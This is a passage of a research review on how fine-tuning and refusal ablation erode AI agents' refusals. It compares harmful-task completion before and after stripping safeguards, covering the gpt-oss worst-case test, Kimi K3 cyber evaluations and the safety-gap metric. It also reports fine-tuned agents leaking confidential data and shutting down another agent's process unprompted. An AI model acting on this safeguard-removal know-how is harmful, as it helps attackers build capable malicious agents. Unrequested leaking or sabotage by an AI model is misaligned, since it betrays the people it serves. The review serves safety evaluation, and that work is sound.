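Both commercial models became much better at harmless coding tasks, with GPT-4o-mini going from 41% to 70% and Gemini from 51% to 84%. But GPT-4o-mini kept more than 90% of its refusals, while Gemini lost more than 80%, and Gemini's attack success rate rose from 50% to 78%. Training on harmless data can evidently remove most of an agent's caution, but it doesn't always.

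The GLM coding agent is the exception. Its success rate on harmless coding tasks rose from 23% to 73%, but it completed about 73% of the harmful tasks it accepted both before and after training, so all of its extra harm came from refusing less. It could probably already do the harmful tasks before training, so improvement on harmless tasks is a poor predictor of how much more harm an agent can do.

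The skill column probably includes some lost caution too, because an agent that abandons a harmful task without saying so counts as having accepted and failed it, and the web benchmark recognises refusals by phrases such as "I can't". The web agents also had instructions to try not to turn down a user's demands, which may be why GLM and Qwen refused only 3% of harmful web tasks before training. Their refusal rates therefore could not fall much. The coding results for Llama may contain a copying error, because the paper prints the same harmless-task score, 71.77%, before and after training.

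Someone building a malicious agent would train on harmful material instead of harmless demonstrations. Which kind of refusal weakens first may then depend on whether that material contains harmful tool calls or harmful written answers, since the model learns the behavior it is trained on. A finding that tool refusals fall faster under one kind of training data would therefore not show that they fall faster in general. Training on one behavior can still affect the other. When Nawal and colleagues trained models on written refusals alone, harmful tool calls fell in the three cases where the model kept using the tool for harmless requests. Adjusting the internal direction linked to written refusal also changed how often four of their seven models called the tool, increasing the rate in some and reducing it in others. When Huang and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for harmful answers, it responded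 in plain chat to a harmful question that it had previously refused.

### Caution that survived further training

Some evidence also suggests that an agent's caution can be durable. Plaut used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 multi-step jobs with simulated tools. Most are legitimate requests that an agent can carry out carelessly. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's medication but doesn't give the new dose. Qwen-2.5-7B guessed a dose and entered it in the record. A language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness.

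All 19 of the open-weight models Plaut tested did badly on safety from the start, though Plaut had expected them to start out safe and become less so with helpfulness training, as they do in chat. On one judge's scores, the best of them got 1.80 for safety, against 2.62 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Since there was little caution to erode, Plaut first had to train some in. Plaut trained four small models on pairs of runs, first to prefer the safer run and then to prefer the more helpful one. After the safety stage, Qwen responded to the medication request by asking for the dose.

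To find out how much of this caution lasted, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone)

A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage undid none of the safety gains, and 0 means that it undid all of them. The average was 0.84, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When helpfulness training came first, however, later safety training undid nearly all of its effect.

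The result suggests that caution taught on tool tasks may hold up better than caution carried over from chat. But it is weak evidence about malicious fine-tuning, because the helpfulness stage was not designed to reward harm. Plaut also could not rule out that this stage was ineffective, and the study used only one benchmark and did not test chat refusals.

### Misconduct that no user requested

Training on tool use can also change what an agent does on its own initiative. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of agents at work. In some records, the agent took hostile steps to finish its job, such as shutting down another agent's process. In a staged scenario where it could leak confidential information, the fine-tuned model did so in 24.9% of runs, compared with 4.6% before training.

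Removing every hostile step from the records made almost no difference, and the model still leaked in 24.6% of runs. Records that were harmless from the start had a smaller effect. Leaking rose to 15.5% with records written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 11.0% with records written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.3% with a public tool-use dataset. The paper concludes that something about the hostile intent spreads through the whole record, a form of what earlier work called phantom transfer, but it doesn't identify what carries it.

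The tests by Hahm and colleagues count harm that a user ordered, but here the model does something nobody requested. A model could become more prone to leaking secrets without becoming more willing to obey a fraudster, or the reverse. Someone building a malicious agent might even see the leaking as a defect, because the secrets could be their own.

The study's four main fine-tuned models had leaking rates from 7% to 25%, but their scores on broad benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, bias, toxicity and truthfulness worsened by similar amounts. Judged by those benchmarks alone, the four would have seemed about equally safe. None of the benchmarks measures refusal of harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether testing chat refusals would have revealed the difference. Each leaking rate comes from 1,000 runs of a single prompt, so it is precise for that prompt but may not hold for others.

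### What a decisive test would need

A study could settle whether caution in action falls faster by giving a model the same harmful requests in chat and with tools, along with harmless versions, at many points during fine-tuning. The first few checkpoints would have to be only a step or two apart because chat refusals can collapse so quickly. The model should also refuse harmful requests with tools often before fine-tuning, so that a decline can be measured. Llama-3.1-8B would be a poor choice, while gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-12B, which both refused nearly 80% of such requests, would be good ones.

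The researchers would need to repeat each run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that harmfulness varied among five similarly fine-tuned copies of the same model, so a gap between chat and tools in one run could arise by chance. The researchers should also commit to a scale before seeing the results, and record whether the agent called a tool at all, because Cartagena and Teixeira found that much of the apparent difference in safety between models came from how often they used tools. Tracking conditioned divergence, Gupta and colleagues' measure, would show whether the model was starting to carry out requests through tool calls that it still refused in chat.

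The computing time required may be part of the reason nobody has done this, since agents take many steps per task and every checkpoint needs its own tests. Plaut's experiments on a single benchmark took about 400 GPU-days, or roughly 20 GPU-hours per training configuration. At that rate, five repeats of two models on three kinds of training data would take about 25 GPU-days, not counting the extra testing at each checkpoint.

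## How much skill survives when refusals are removed

Removing an agent's refusals makes it more dangerous only if it can still complete the tasks it would have refused. Researchers can test this by giving the same multi-step tasks to a model and to a copy altered to refuse less, then comparing what each completes. Few have done this with agents, and their results disagree. Some altered copies did about as well as the original, some did better, and one could barely use its tools. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people made and ran the copies.

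### An early test with Llama 3.1

In *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024) took the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues had developed for chat and applied it to two of Meta's open-weight models. They gave the models tools to search the web, read files, send simulated email and make simulated cryptocurrency payments, then tested them on 28 harmful tasks and 24 benign ones. One harmful task was to offer a senator money for a vote, read the reply and send the payment.

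Lermen and colleagues tested 28 harmful requests in plain chat, and the unmodified models refused all of them. The table shows the results with tools, before and after ablation.

| Model | Harmful tasks completed (of 28) | Harmful tasks refused | Benign tasks completed (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18 → 26 | 7 → 0 | 21 → 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 → 26 | 3 → 0 | 22 → 19 |

The 70B model's results are consistent with ablation removing refusals and changing nothing else. It completed eight more harmful tasks after ablation, and the seven refusals that disappeared can account for seven of them. The 8B model also completed eight more, but it had refused only three, so at least five of the gains came from tasks it had previously accepted and failed. Ablation doesn't teach a model new skills, so something else must explain these gains. The original 8B model may have abandoned some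 tasks partway through without saying so, which Lermen and colleagues could have missed because they checked only final answers. The gains may also be due to chance.

Grading is another possible cause. For some tasks, the only evidence of success was the agent's own report, and a more compliant agent may be quicker to report success.

Across the two models, agents completed 43 of 48 benign tasks before ablation and 38 of 48 after. The drop was not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than 20 percentage points. Lermen and colleagues used a system prompt telling the model that no rules bound it. The prompt was the same in the chat and tool tests, so it can't explain the gap between them, but the unmodified agents might have refused more without it.

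### Security agents with and without refusals

David and Gervais (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They paired four official models with less-restricted derivatives published by third parties and ran all of them in the same harness. Each agent worked on small programs with planted flaws, in a sandbox isolated from outside systems. The 30 tasks were of five kinds: finding the flaw, checking whether the program could ever reach the flawed code, showing that the flaw could be triggered, confirming that a repair worked, and writing a report. Automatic checks decided whether the agent had succeeded.

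David and Gervais wanted to know whether safety training gets in the way of legitimate security work that looks like an attack. The agents had permission to do everything the tasks required, so the study did not test harmful behaviour. The result is still relevant to misuse because an attacker needs many of the same skills.

Each model ran every task five times, for 150 runs per model. Google's official Gemma 4 31B also ran with two other prompts, bringing the total to 1,500 runs. David and Gervais then ran 800 more on ordinary coding tasks such as fixing small bugs. The table pools their two sets of coding tasks, which gives 100 runs per model. The evidence score, from 0 to 5, measures how far a run read the right file and named the right function, problem and supporting details. Each cell lists the official model first and the derivative second.

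| Model pair | Security tasks completed | Evidence score | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% / 14.0% | 3.27 / 3.91 | 0% / 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% / 10.7% | 1.64 / 4.12 | 0% / 41% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% / 2.0% | 3.17 / 3.21 | 1% / 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3% / 0.0% | 2.80 / 0.21 | 1% / 0% |

The coding results make it hard to believe that safety training suppressed Gemma's security skill and that the derivatives recovered it, as the security results alone suggest. If safety training had lowered the official models' scores because security work resembles crime, they should still have done well on ordinary bugs, which call for no caution. Instead they completed none of the coding tasks, and the derivatives' advantage was larger there than on security. Whatever was wrong with the official models affected both kinds of work.

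Two other results support the same conclusion. None of the 31B runs contained a refusal, so the derivative had no refusals to remove. When David and Gervais told the official 31B model that the work was authorised and defensive, it completed none of its 150 runs, compared with one completed run without that assurance.

A recent 31-billion-parameter model from Google can probably fix at least one small bug, so something about the setup probably didn't suit it. In an earlier version of the harness that accepted only correctly formatted tool calls, the official model failed on tool use in all 50 test runs, while the derivative did so in one. David and Gervais then made the harness more forgiving, which removed the tool failures, but the official model still completed none of the same 50 runs. They describe this as a gap in general ability in this harness and don't identify its source.

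The Qwen models differed by eight successes to three, which could easily be chance. The Llama result is more serious because the derivative failed on tool use in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model. It was nearly useless as an agent, though someone who tried it only in chat might have thought it a good uncensored model.

Even the Gemma derivatives were weak. They improved at finding flaws, checking whether the flawed code was reachable and writing reports, but no Gemma model triggered a flaw or verified a repair to the standard the checks required. The statistical evidence for their advantage is also weaker when runs are grouped by task, because repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together. When David and Gervais grouped them this way, the odds that the 31B gap arose by chance were roughly one in 40, compared with about one in 100,000 if each run is treated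 as independent.

### Why published derivatives make poor controls

An ideal experiment would change only a model's refusals. Comparing an official model with a derivative downloaded from the internet falls well short of that, because the derivative's publisher may have trained it as well as edited it, compressed it differently to run on smaller hardware (quantisation), or packaged it with a different chat template. The chat template is the file that arranges system prompts and messages into the format the model expects. David and Gervais warn about all three differences and call the derivatives "empirical probes, not clean causal counterfactuals".

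*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) shows how easily comparisons between official models and their ablated versions can go wrong. Fafuła tested two official models, a 26B Gemma 4 and a 30B Qwen3, against ablated versions from a single publisher. Each model received the same briefing papers and had to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in the coming week. The ablated Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt. Fafuła noticed this only after checking the text that reached the model piece by piece, and then discarded the run and repeated it with the official template. An earlier pilot had used versions compressed with different software, and its main finding disappeared when Fafuła switched to uncompressed models.

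The repeated experiment still found differences, even though no model ever refused to make a prediction and ablation therefore had no refusals to remove. The ablated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the official one, and the ablated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The ablated Qwen also reported more confidence than its parent, while the ablated Gemma reported slightly less. None of the models could predict the market, so these differences reflect inclination and provide little evidence about skill. For an agent, though, a change in inclination can matter as much as a change in skill. A more optimistic agent might continue with a plan that its parent would have dropped, which could help or hurt its user.

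Ablation can also break a model. Gupta and colleagues deleted the refusal direction in Gemma-3-27B and tested the model on harmful requests with tools. Its output had degenerated, and they caution against counting its result as a gain in safety because it reflects a collapse in ability. A tester who looked only at unsafe tool calls might have made that mistake.

### Skill that refusals had hidden

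Researchers can make a cleaner comparison by altering the models themselves, checking them for damage and testing the original and altered versions in the same way. Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Willing but Unable* with three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model. They wanted examples of flawed code to train software that detects flaws, so they asked the models to rewrite safe programs to contain one well-known database vulnerability. Each task was a single edit without tools, so the study doesn't test agents directly, but it separates willingness from ability unusually well.

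Carleo and colleagues ran 20 longer programs, mostly complete web applications, and 50 short ones, three times each. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the longer programs first, then the figure for the short ones.

| Model size | Refused before ablation | Flaw inserted before ablation | Flaw inserted after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0% / 7% | 32% / 50% | 25% / 48% |
| 7B | 73% / 5% | 22% / 94% | 90% / 89% |
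| 14B | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 88% / 97% |

The 14B model looked incapable before ablation because it never produced the flaw, but afterward it was among the best. The smallest model almost never refused to begin with, and ablation didn't help it. It understood the request but couldn't carry it out. In the failures Carleo and colleagues inspected, it had often copied the safe program and added a comment, or changed the wrong part.

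On the short programs, where the 7B model had rarely refused, its success rate fell from 94% to 89% after ablation. That drop is about the size of the variation between runs, so the test detected little or no loss of skill. Carleo and colleagues had also checked each edited model for general damage and redone the edit if it failed. A serious attacker could do the same, but anyone who downloads an already edited model has to trust that its publisher did.

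The 7B model refused on 73% of the longer programs but only 5% of the short ones, even though the requested flaw and the instructions were the same for both sets. Anyone who had tested it only on short programs would have concluded that it hardly ever refused.

### Multiplying compliance by accuracy

If refusing and failing are separate ways for a harmful request to come to nothing, a tester could measure each by itself and combine them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, built software for doing so. It strips a model's safeguards, by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, and compares the result with the original using one number:

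effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The compliance rate is the share of dangerous open-ended questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks that the model answers instead of refusing. Accuracy comes from a separate multiple-choice test on related science, whose questions models rarely refuse because they are harmless. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred to score the answers to the dangerous questions, but they knew of no test that did this and thought publishing one could be a security risk.

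Suppose a model complies with 20% of dangerous questions and has an accuracy of 50%. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.10. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95% but lowers accuracy to 45%, the score rises to about 0.43, making the model more than four times as dangerous by this measure. Its accuracy would have to fall below 11% to cancel out the effect of the lost refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference between the two scores, 0.33 here, the safety gap.

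One study compared Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion with versions stripped of their safeguards. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous questions, while stripped versions complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% on the biology questions for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. The gap in dangerous capability between the original and stripped models therefore widened with size, mainly because larger models had more knowledge for the refusals to block.

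The measure overstates the ability of small models. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guessed every time would get 25% right. If it also complied with 95% of dangerous questions, it would score 0.24 for dangerous capability. The smallest Llama could answer about 40% of the questions without guessing, and the largest about 80%. That share doubled, while raw accuracy rose by only about half.

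Multiplying the two rates also assumes that the model would do as well on the requests it declines as on the ones it accepts. It might not, because a model might accept only mild requests, which are often easier, or refuse crude, simple ones and fail to recognise that complicated ones are harmful. In the invented example, the original model might be able to handle all of the 20% of requests it accepts, or none of them, so its true score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.20. The stripped model accepts nearly everything, so its range is only 0.40 to 0.45. The assumption therefore matters much less for a thoroughly stripped model than for one that still refuses a lot. Even if the original model scores 0.20 and the stripped model 0.40, stripping doubles the danger.

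Carleo and colleagues provide a rare test of whether a model would succeed on the tasks it refuses as often as on those it accepts. Before ablation, the 7B model accepted about 27% of the longer programs and inserted the flaw in about 81% of those. After ablation, it accepted all of them and succeeded on 90%. The programs it had refused were evidently no harder for it than the ones it had accepted, so applying the earlier 81% success rate to all the programs would have given a good estimate. However, one kind of code edit in one model family is a narrow basis for a general rule.

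A more serious weakness is that the accuracy figure comes from different and easier work than the harm in question. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product overestimates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes. Multiple-choice questions can also miss a loss of skill. In their multiple-choice test, neither fine-tuning nor ablation caused a clear loss. They also had the models answer harmless trivia questions in their own words, with another language model grading the answers. On that test, fine-tuned versions typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with a smaller loss in larger models, while ablated versions scored about the same as the originals.

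Fine-tuning may not always reduce a model's skill more than ablation does. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned on very small datasets, and OpenAI found that its gpt-oss model kept most of its general ability after rewards were used to remove its refusals. David and Gervais' ablated Llama derivative failed badly.

Question-answering scores can also understate how much skill an agent has lost, because an agent has to get many steps right in a row and small losses multiply. An agent that makes the correct move 99% of the time and can't recover from mistakes will finish a 20-step task about 82% of the time. If ablation or fine-tuning cut its reliability to 96%, it would finish only about 44% of the time, but a tester who asked it single questions would see a loss of only three points. Real agents can often recover from errors, which reduces this effect, but a loss of a few points in chat can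 still become a large one in long tasks.

### Larger open-weight agents

The largest model in these comparisons of agents has 70 billion parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, puts its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, more than 40 times that size. Results from small models may not carry over to models that large. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes ablation at the scale of the most advanced models as uncertain and says it degrades performance in many cases. Size is also a practical obstacle. Dombrowski and colleagues could not ablate the 405B Llama with their software on the eight high-end processors they had, though they did fine-tune a compressed version with separate code. Better-funded attackers would have fewer such problems.

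The best public information on a very large open-weight agent comes from a test of a model whose refusals had not been removed. Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations.

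K3 apparently refused little of this kind of work to begin with, so its results as released are probably close to what an ablated copy could achieve. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps with their system-level safeguards switched off, and GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model for this work, reached step 11. On a separate test of 41 known browser flaws, K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most severe outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

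A lack of skill therefore held K3 back. Ablation would not have fixed this, although further training might have. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing the attack does not show that K3 could break into a well-run company.

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said that it had cut the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If Moonshot did this by training the model to decline, removing refusals should undo the cut. If the model instead knows less about attacks, removing refusals should not restore that knowledge, and someone would have to teach the model the missing skill again. Comparing K3.1 Pro with a copy that has its refusals ablated, on the same simulated network, would help to distinguish these cases, provided that the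 testers also checked that ablation had not damaged the copy.

### Computer-use agents

There is even less evidence on agents that operate a browser or desktop. A literature search found no study in which researchers deliberately fine-tuned a computer-use agent for harm and then measured what it could do. The remaining evidence comes from studies of unmodified agents and of agents whose training was harmless.

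*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) gave malicious computer tasks to nine leading models and found that all of them tended to comply and complete some of the work. Newer models completed more than their predecessors, with Gemini 2.5 Pro 5 percentage points ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Agents that worked through the screen completed 28% of the malicious tasks on average, while UI-TARS-1.5, a model built specifically to operate graphical interfaces, completed 42%. According to the study, agents with a command line are considerably riskier because they can run harmful commands directly, without having to find the right button.

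These figures suggest that lack of skill limited screen-based agents in 2025 at least as much as refusals did. The comparison with UI-TARS is loose, since the models differ in much more than their training on interfaces, but it fits the results of Hahm and colleagues, whose web agents became more harmful mainly because they became more skilled. In agents that rarely refuse, ablation would have few refusals to remove. Training in browser use, which any developer of a legitimate assistant would also provide, would probably add more to the harm they could do.

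## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Removing a model's refusals reveals only what it can already do, but an attacker with money and expertise could also train it to do more. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated such an attacker by fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then compared the fine-tuned version with models already available. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

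Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That is weak evidence of safety, because an attacker can modify the model. Published weights can't be recalled, so the worst case is most useful to know before release. The developer has the best tools to test for it, since it owns the system that trained the model. But it also has a stake in the result, because a bad one could mean not releasing a finished model.

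### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker lacked the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The assumption about expertise looks safer than the one about computing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours of high-end processor time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million, also a seven-figure sum. The attacker might be able to pay for the final training run, but not for the know-how, data and failed experiments that come before it. Running the finished model is far cheaper because it fits on a single processor with 80 gigabytes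 of memory.

To simulate this attacker, Wallace and colleagues used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. Few criminals have anything as good, so in that respect the test probably overstates what most attackers could achieve.

The test leaves out attackers with more resources. METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before release and noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider them. METR's example was a start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the new weights, which other people could then misuse without having the budget to retrain the model themselves.

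### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Wallace and colleagues rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it maintained its performance on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI had already used the same process to make "helpful-only" versions of its closed models, including ChatGPT agent, for internal testing.

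The published result covers only the end of training, so it doesn't show whether the model stopped refusing with tools before it stopped refusing in chat. Wallace and colleagues could have measured both during training, but they were interested in the worst case, not in how the model reached it.

The second stage was meant to add skill. For cybersecurity, the model trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges from high-school and college hacking competitions and from an uncategorised collection. In these puzzles, the player has to break into a deliberately flawed program or decode a message to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzles suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answer automatically. The model worked on an isolated computer with a command line and a web browser. Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions, and they saw no cases of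 the model using the browser to cheat.

OpenAI used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept two harder tests for the end. One was a set of professional-level challenges, and the other was five simulated networks in which the model had to plan an attack and chain several steps together. They rated four of the networks easy and one medium.

Training appeared to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the error bars. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3, its closed reasoning model. Without hints, every model scored 0% on the simulated networks.

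OpenAI's two accounts disagree about how the models performed when given hints, which consisted of a rough plan of attack. According to the model card, no model solved any network even with hints, whereas Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints. The paper's results are for a near-final version of gpt-oss and the card's are mostly for the released one, which may explain the difference. The disagreement matters because a human attacker with some experience could supply such a plan, so a model that succeeds only with one would be quite useful to a professional, though not to a novice.

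In biology, fine-tuning raised the model's scores more, partly because the original refused some of the questions. The fine-tuned model was still weaker than o3 overall. Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of open-weight models without significantly advancing them.

### Why cyber training added so little

The original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests, so the first stage had no refusals to remove. Requests to solve competition puzzles look legitimate, and most of them are.

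Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as a comparison for a 32-billion-parameter coding model. On some capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss described in general terms how one might solve the puzzle but didn't take the steps. Meta suggests that these were "soft refusals" and that they may help explain why gpt-oss solved none of the hardest challenges. But there were only eight of those, and each of the other three models solved just one. If soft refusals had held gpt-oss back much in OpenAI's tests, removing them should have clearly improved its results, but Wallace and colleagues found no meaningful benefit.

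The browser didn't help either. Even after training with it, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the failures came from weaknesses that would hurt an agent in any job and had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misjudged its tools' time limits, and gave up and guessed. It also had trouble reading tool output, made poor use of hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as a general agent, so it isn't surprising that training on 264 puzzles did little to fix these weaknesses.

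This result fits the warning in OpenAI's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning that a model can't improve at a task it never completes. Training directly on the simulated networks would probably have failed for that reason, unless the trainers had split the task into smaller steps that the model sometimes completed.

Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate successful solutions from a stronger OpenAI model, and having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None of the additional methods improved performance by more than four percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

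### The estimate of 367 attempts

Someone attacking a real target can keep trying, so Wallace and colleagues estimated how far persistence alone would take the model. They measured how the share of professional challenges solved at least once grew with the number of attempts, k, and fitted a curve to it:

share solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α measures how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. A model that keeps making the same mistake has a lower α, so each further attempt helps less.

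If a model had a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would solve about 72% of challenges within 12 independent attempts. If α were 0.5, it would solve only about 31%.

Based on a curve fitted to its results, the fine-tuned model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional challenges. By the same formula, reaching 50% would take at most half as many attempts, or about 184, and fewer if the attempts resemble each other.

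How much of an obstacle this is depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-resourced attacker could make hundreds of attempts to find flaws in open-source code on a private machine, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not. The attacker would also need a quick and easy way to recognise success. A capture-the-flag puzzle provides one, but with real software the attacker may have to check hundreds of false leads.

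The figure is an extrapolation, and Wallace and colleagues call the method naive. Some of the challenges may be beyond the model altogether, in which case the curve would level off below 75% regardless of the number of attempts. But better tools could raise the chance of success on each attempt and sharply reduce the number of attempts needed.

### Weaknesses of the design

OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, which was itself below the level OpenAI calls "High", where a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either field.

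The second step is hard for outsiders to check because OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that the decision was holistic. It later said it had set internal thresholds in advance for one of the two fields, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore know that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not what result would have stopped the release.

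METR reviewed the study under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's published account. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The review still changed the study. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and believes that OpenAI at least partly addressed all six. In one of the six, METR asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability.

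OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rival models it was compared with. In biology, those were three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI did not train to drop their safeguards or gain extra skill. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' worst-case abilities. The bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it does not undermine the conclusion that the release added little to what was already available. But the scores would mislead anyone who used them to judge how dangerous the rivals were.

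The cyber tests had a larger gap, because they compared gpt-oss only with o3, which nobody can download. They support the claim that gpt-oss was below an absolute danger level, but they give no direct evidence of how much it added to what other open-weight models could already do. Meta later provided some evidence, though only for models as released. It gave four open-weight models ten attempts at each of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. gpt-oss-120b solved 11, only slightly more than Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own model, which each solved 10. Llama 4 Maverick solved 7.

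The study was also less thorough than "worst case" suggests. The training set was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The harness gave the model basic tools, though earlier research had found that agents perform better with harnesses that track progress and delegate parts of a job to other agents. OpenAI describes its cyber scores as likely lower bounds. An attacker with a year to work might do better than OpenAI did in the weeks before a launch, even with inferior training software.

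Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous work. This is less of a problem for cybersecurity than it sounds, because Wallace and colleagues rely mainly on the model's failures. Solving puzzles would not prove that a model can break into a company, but an agent that can't break into an easy simulated network is unlikely to break into a real one.

That reasoning doesn't extend to ordinary crime. Sending fraudulent emails or harassing someone takes much less skill than breaking into a network, and an agent like gpt-oss may already have enough. The first stage of training matters most for those uses. Wallace and colleagues did not measure how many such tasks the altered model could complete with tools. OpenAI's safety framework tracks severe harms and does not cover these crimes.

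### Comparable tests in 2026

The scores describe models from mid-2025, and open-weight agents have since become much better at the things gpt-oss did badly. Kimi K3 got through the corporate network in the UK AISI and CAISI test once in ten attempts, whereas gpt-oss had failed on all five of OpenAI's simpler networks. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that K3 interpreted feedback from its tools correctly and recovered from failed approaches. GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model, had often completed the first stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in one of the same test suites. K3 still produced no verified solution in Irregular's hardest tests.

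Given this progress, OpenAI's 2025 finding that fine-tuning barely helped gpt-oss is a poor guide to what fine-tuning would do for K3. If weak general agent skills held gpt-oss back, a newer model with stronger skills may gain more from the same cyber training. It would also succeed often enough for reinforcement learning to have something to reward.

Few developers appear to have repeated the exercise. The closest counterpart is a test that Thinking Machines ran on Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small before releasing their weights. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests, then ran its tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking ability on them. The company found no danger beyond that of existing open-weight models, and it credits OpenAI with the framework.

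The table compares this test with OpenAI's and with two others from 2026 that left the model as it was.

| Test | Model | Refusals removed | Trained for harmful skill | Scores published for an altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss-120b | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling, Inkling-Small | Yes | None reported | No |
| Meta | Code World Model | No | No | None made |
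| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | No | No | None made |

Thinking Machines' test corresponds to the first of OpenAI's two stages. Neither the company's account of the test nor its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives scores for the altered models, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to the strongest open-weight models or whether they lost ability when they stopped refusing. The company also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling, and one of them, FAR.AI, looked for dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons-related science.

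Meta did not test malicious fine-tuning because it assumed the attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, but it plans to add such tests later. The assumption is hard to defend for open weights, since one expert can publish an altered model for others to download. The two institutes' results for K3 likewise cover only the skill it had on release, not the skill an attacker could add. No government institute appears to have published a test in 2026 that includes both of OpenAI's stages.

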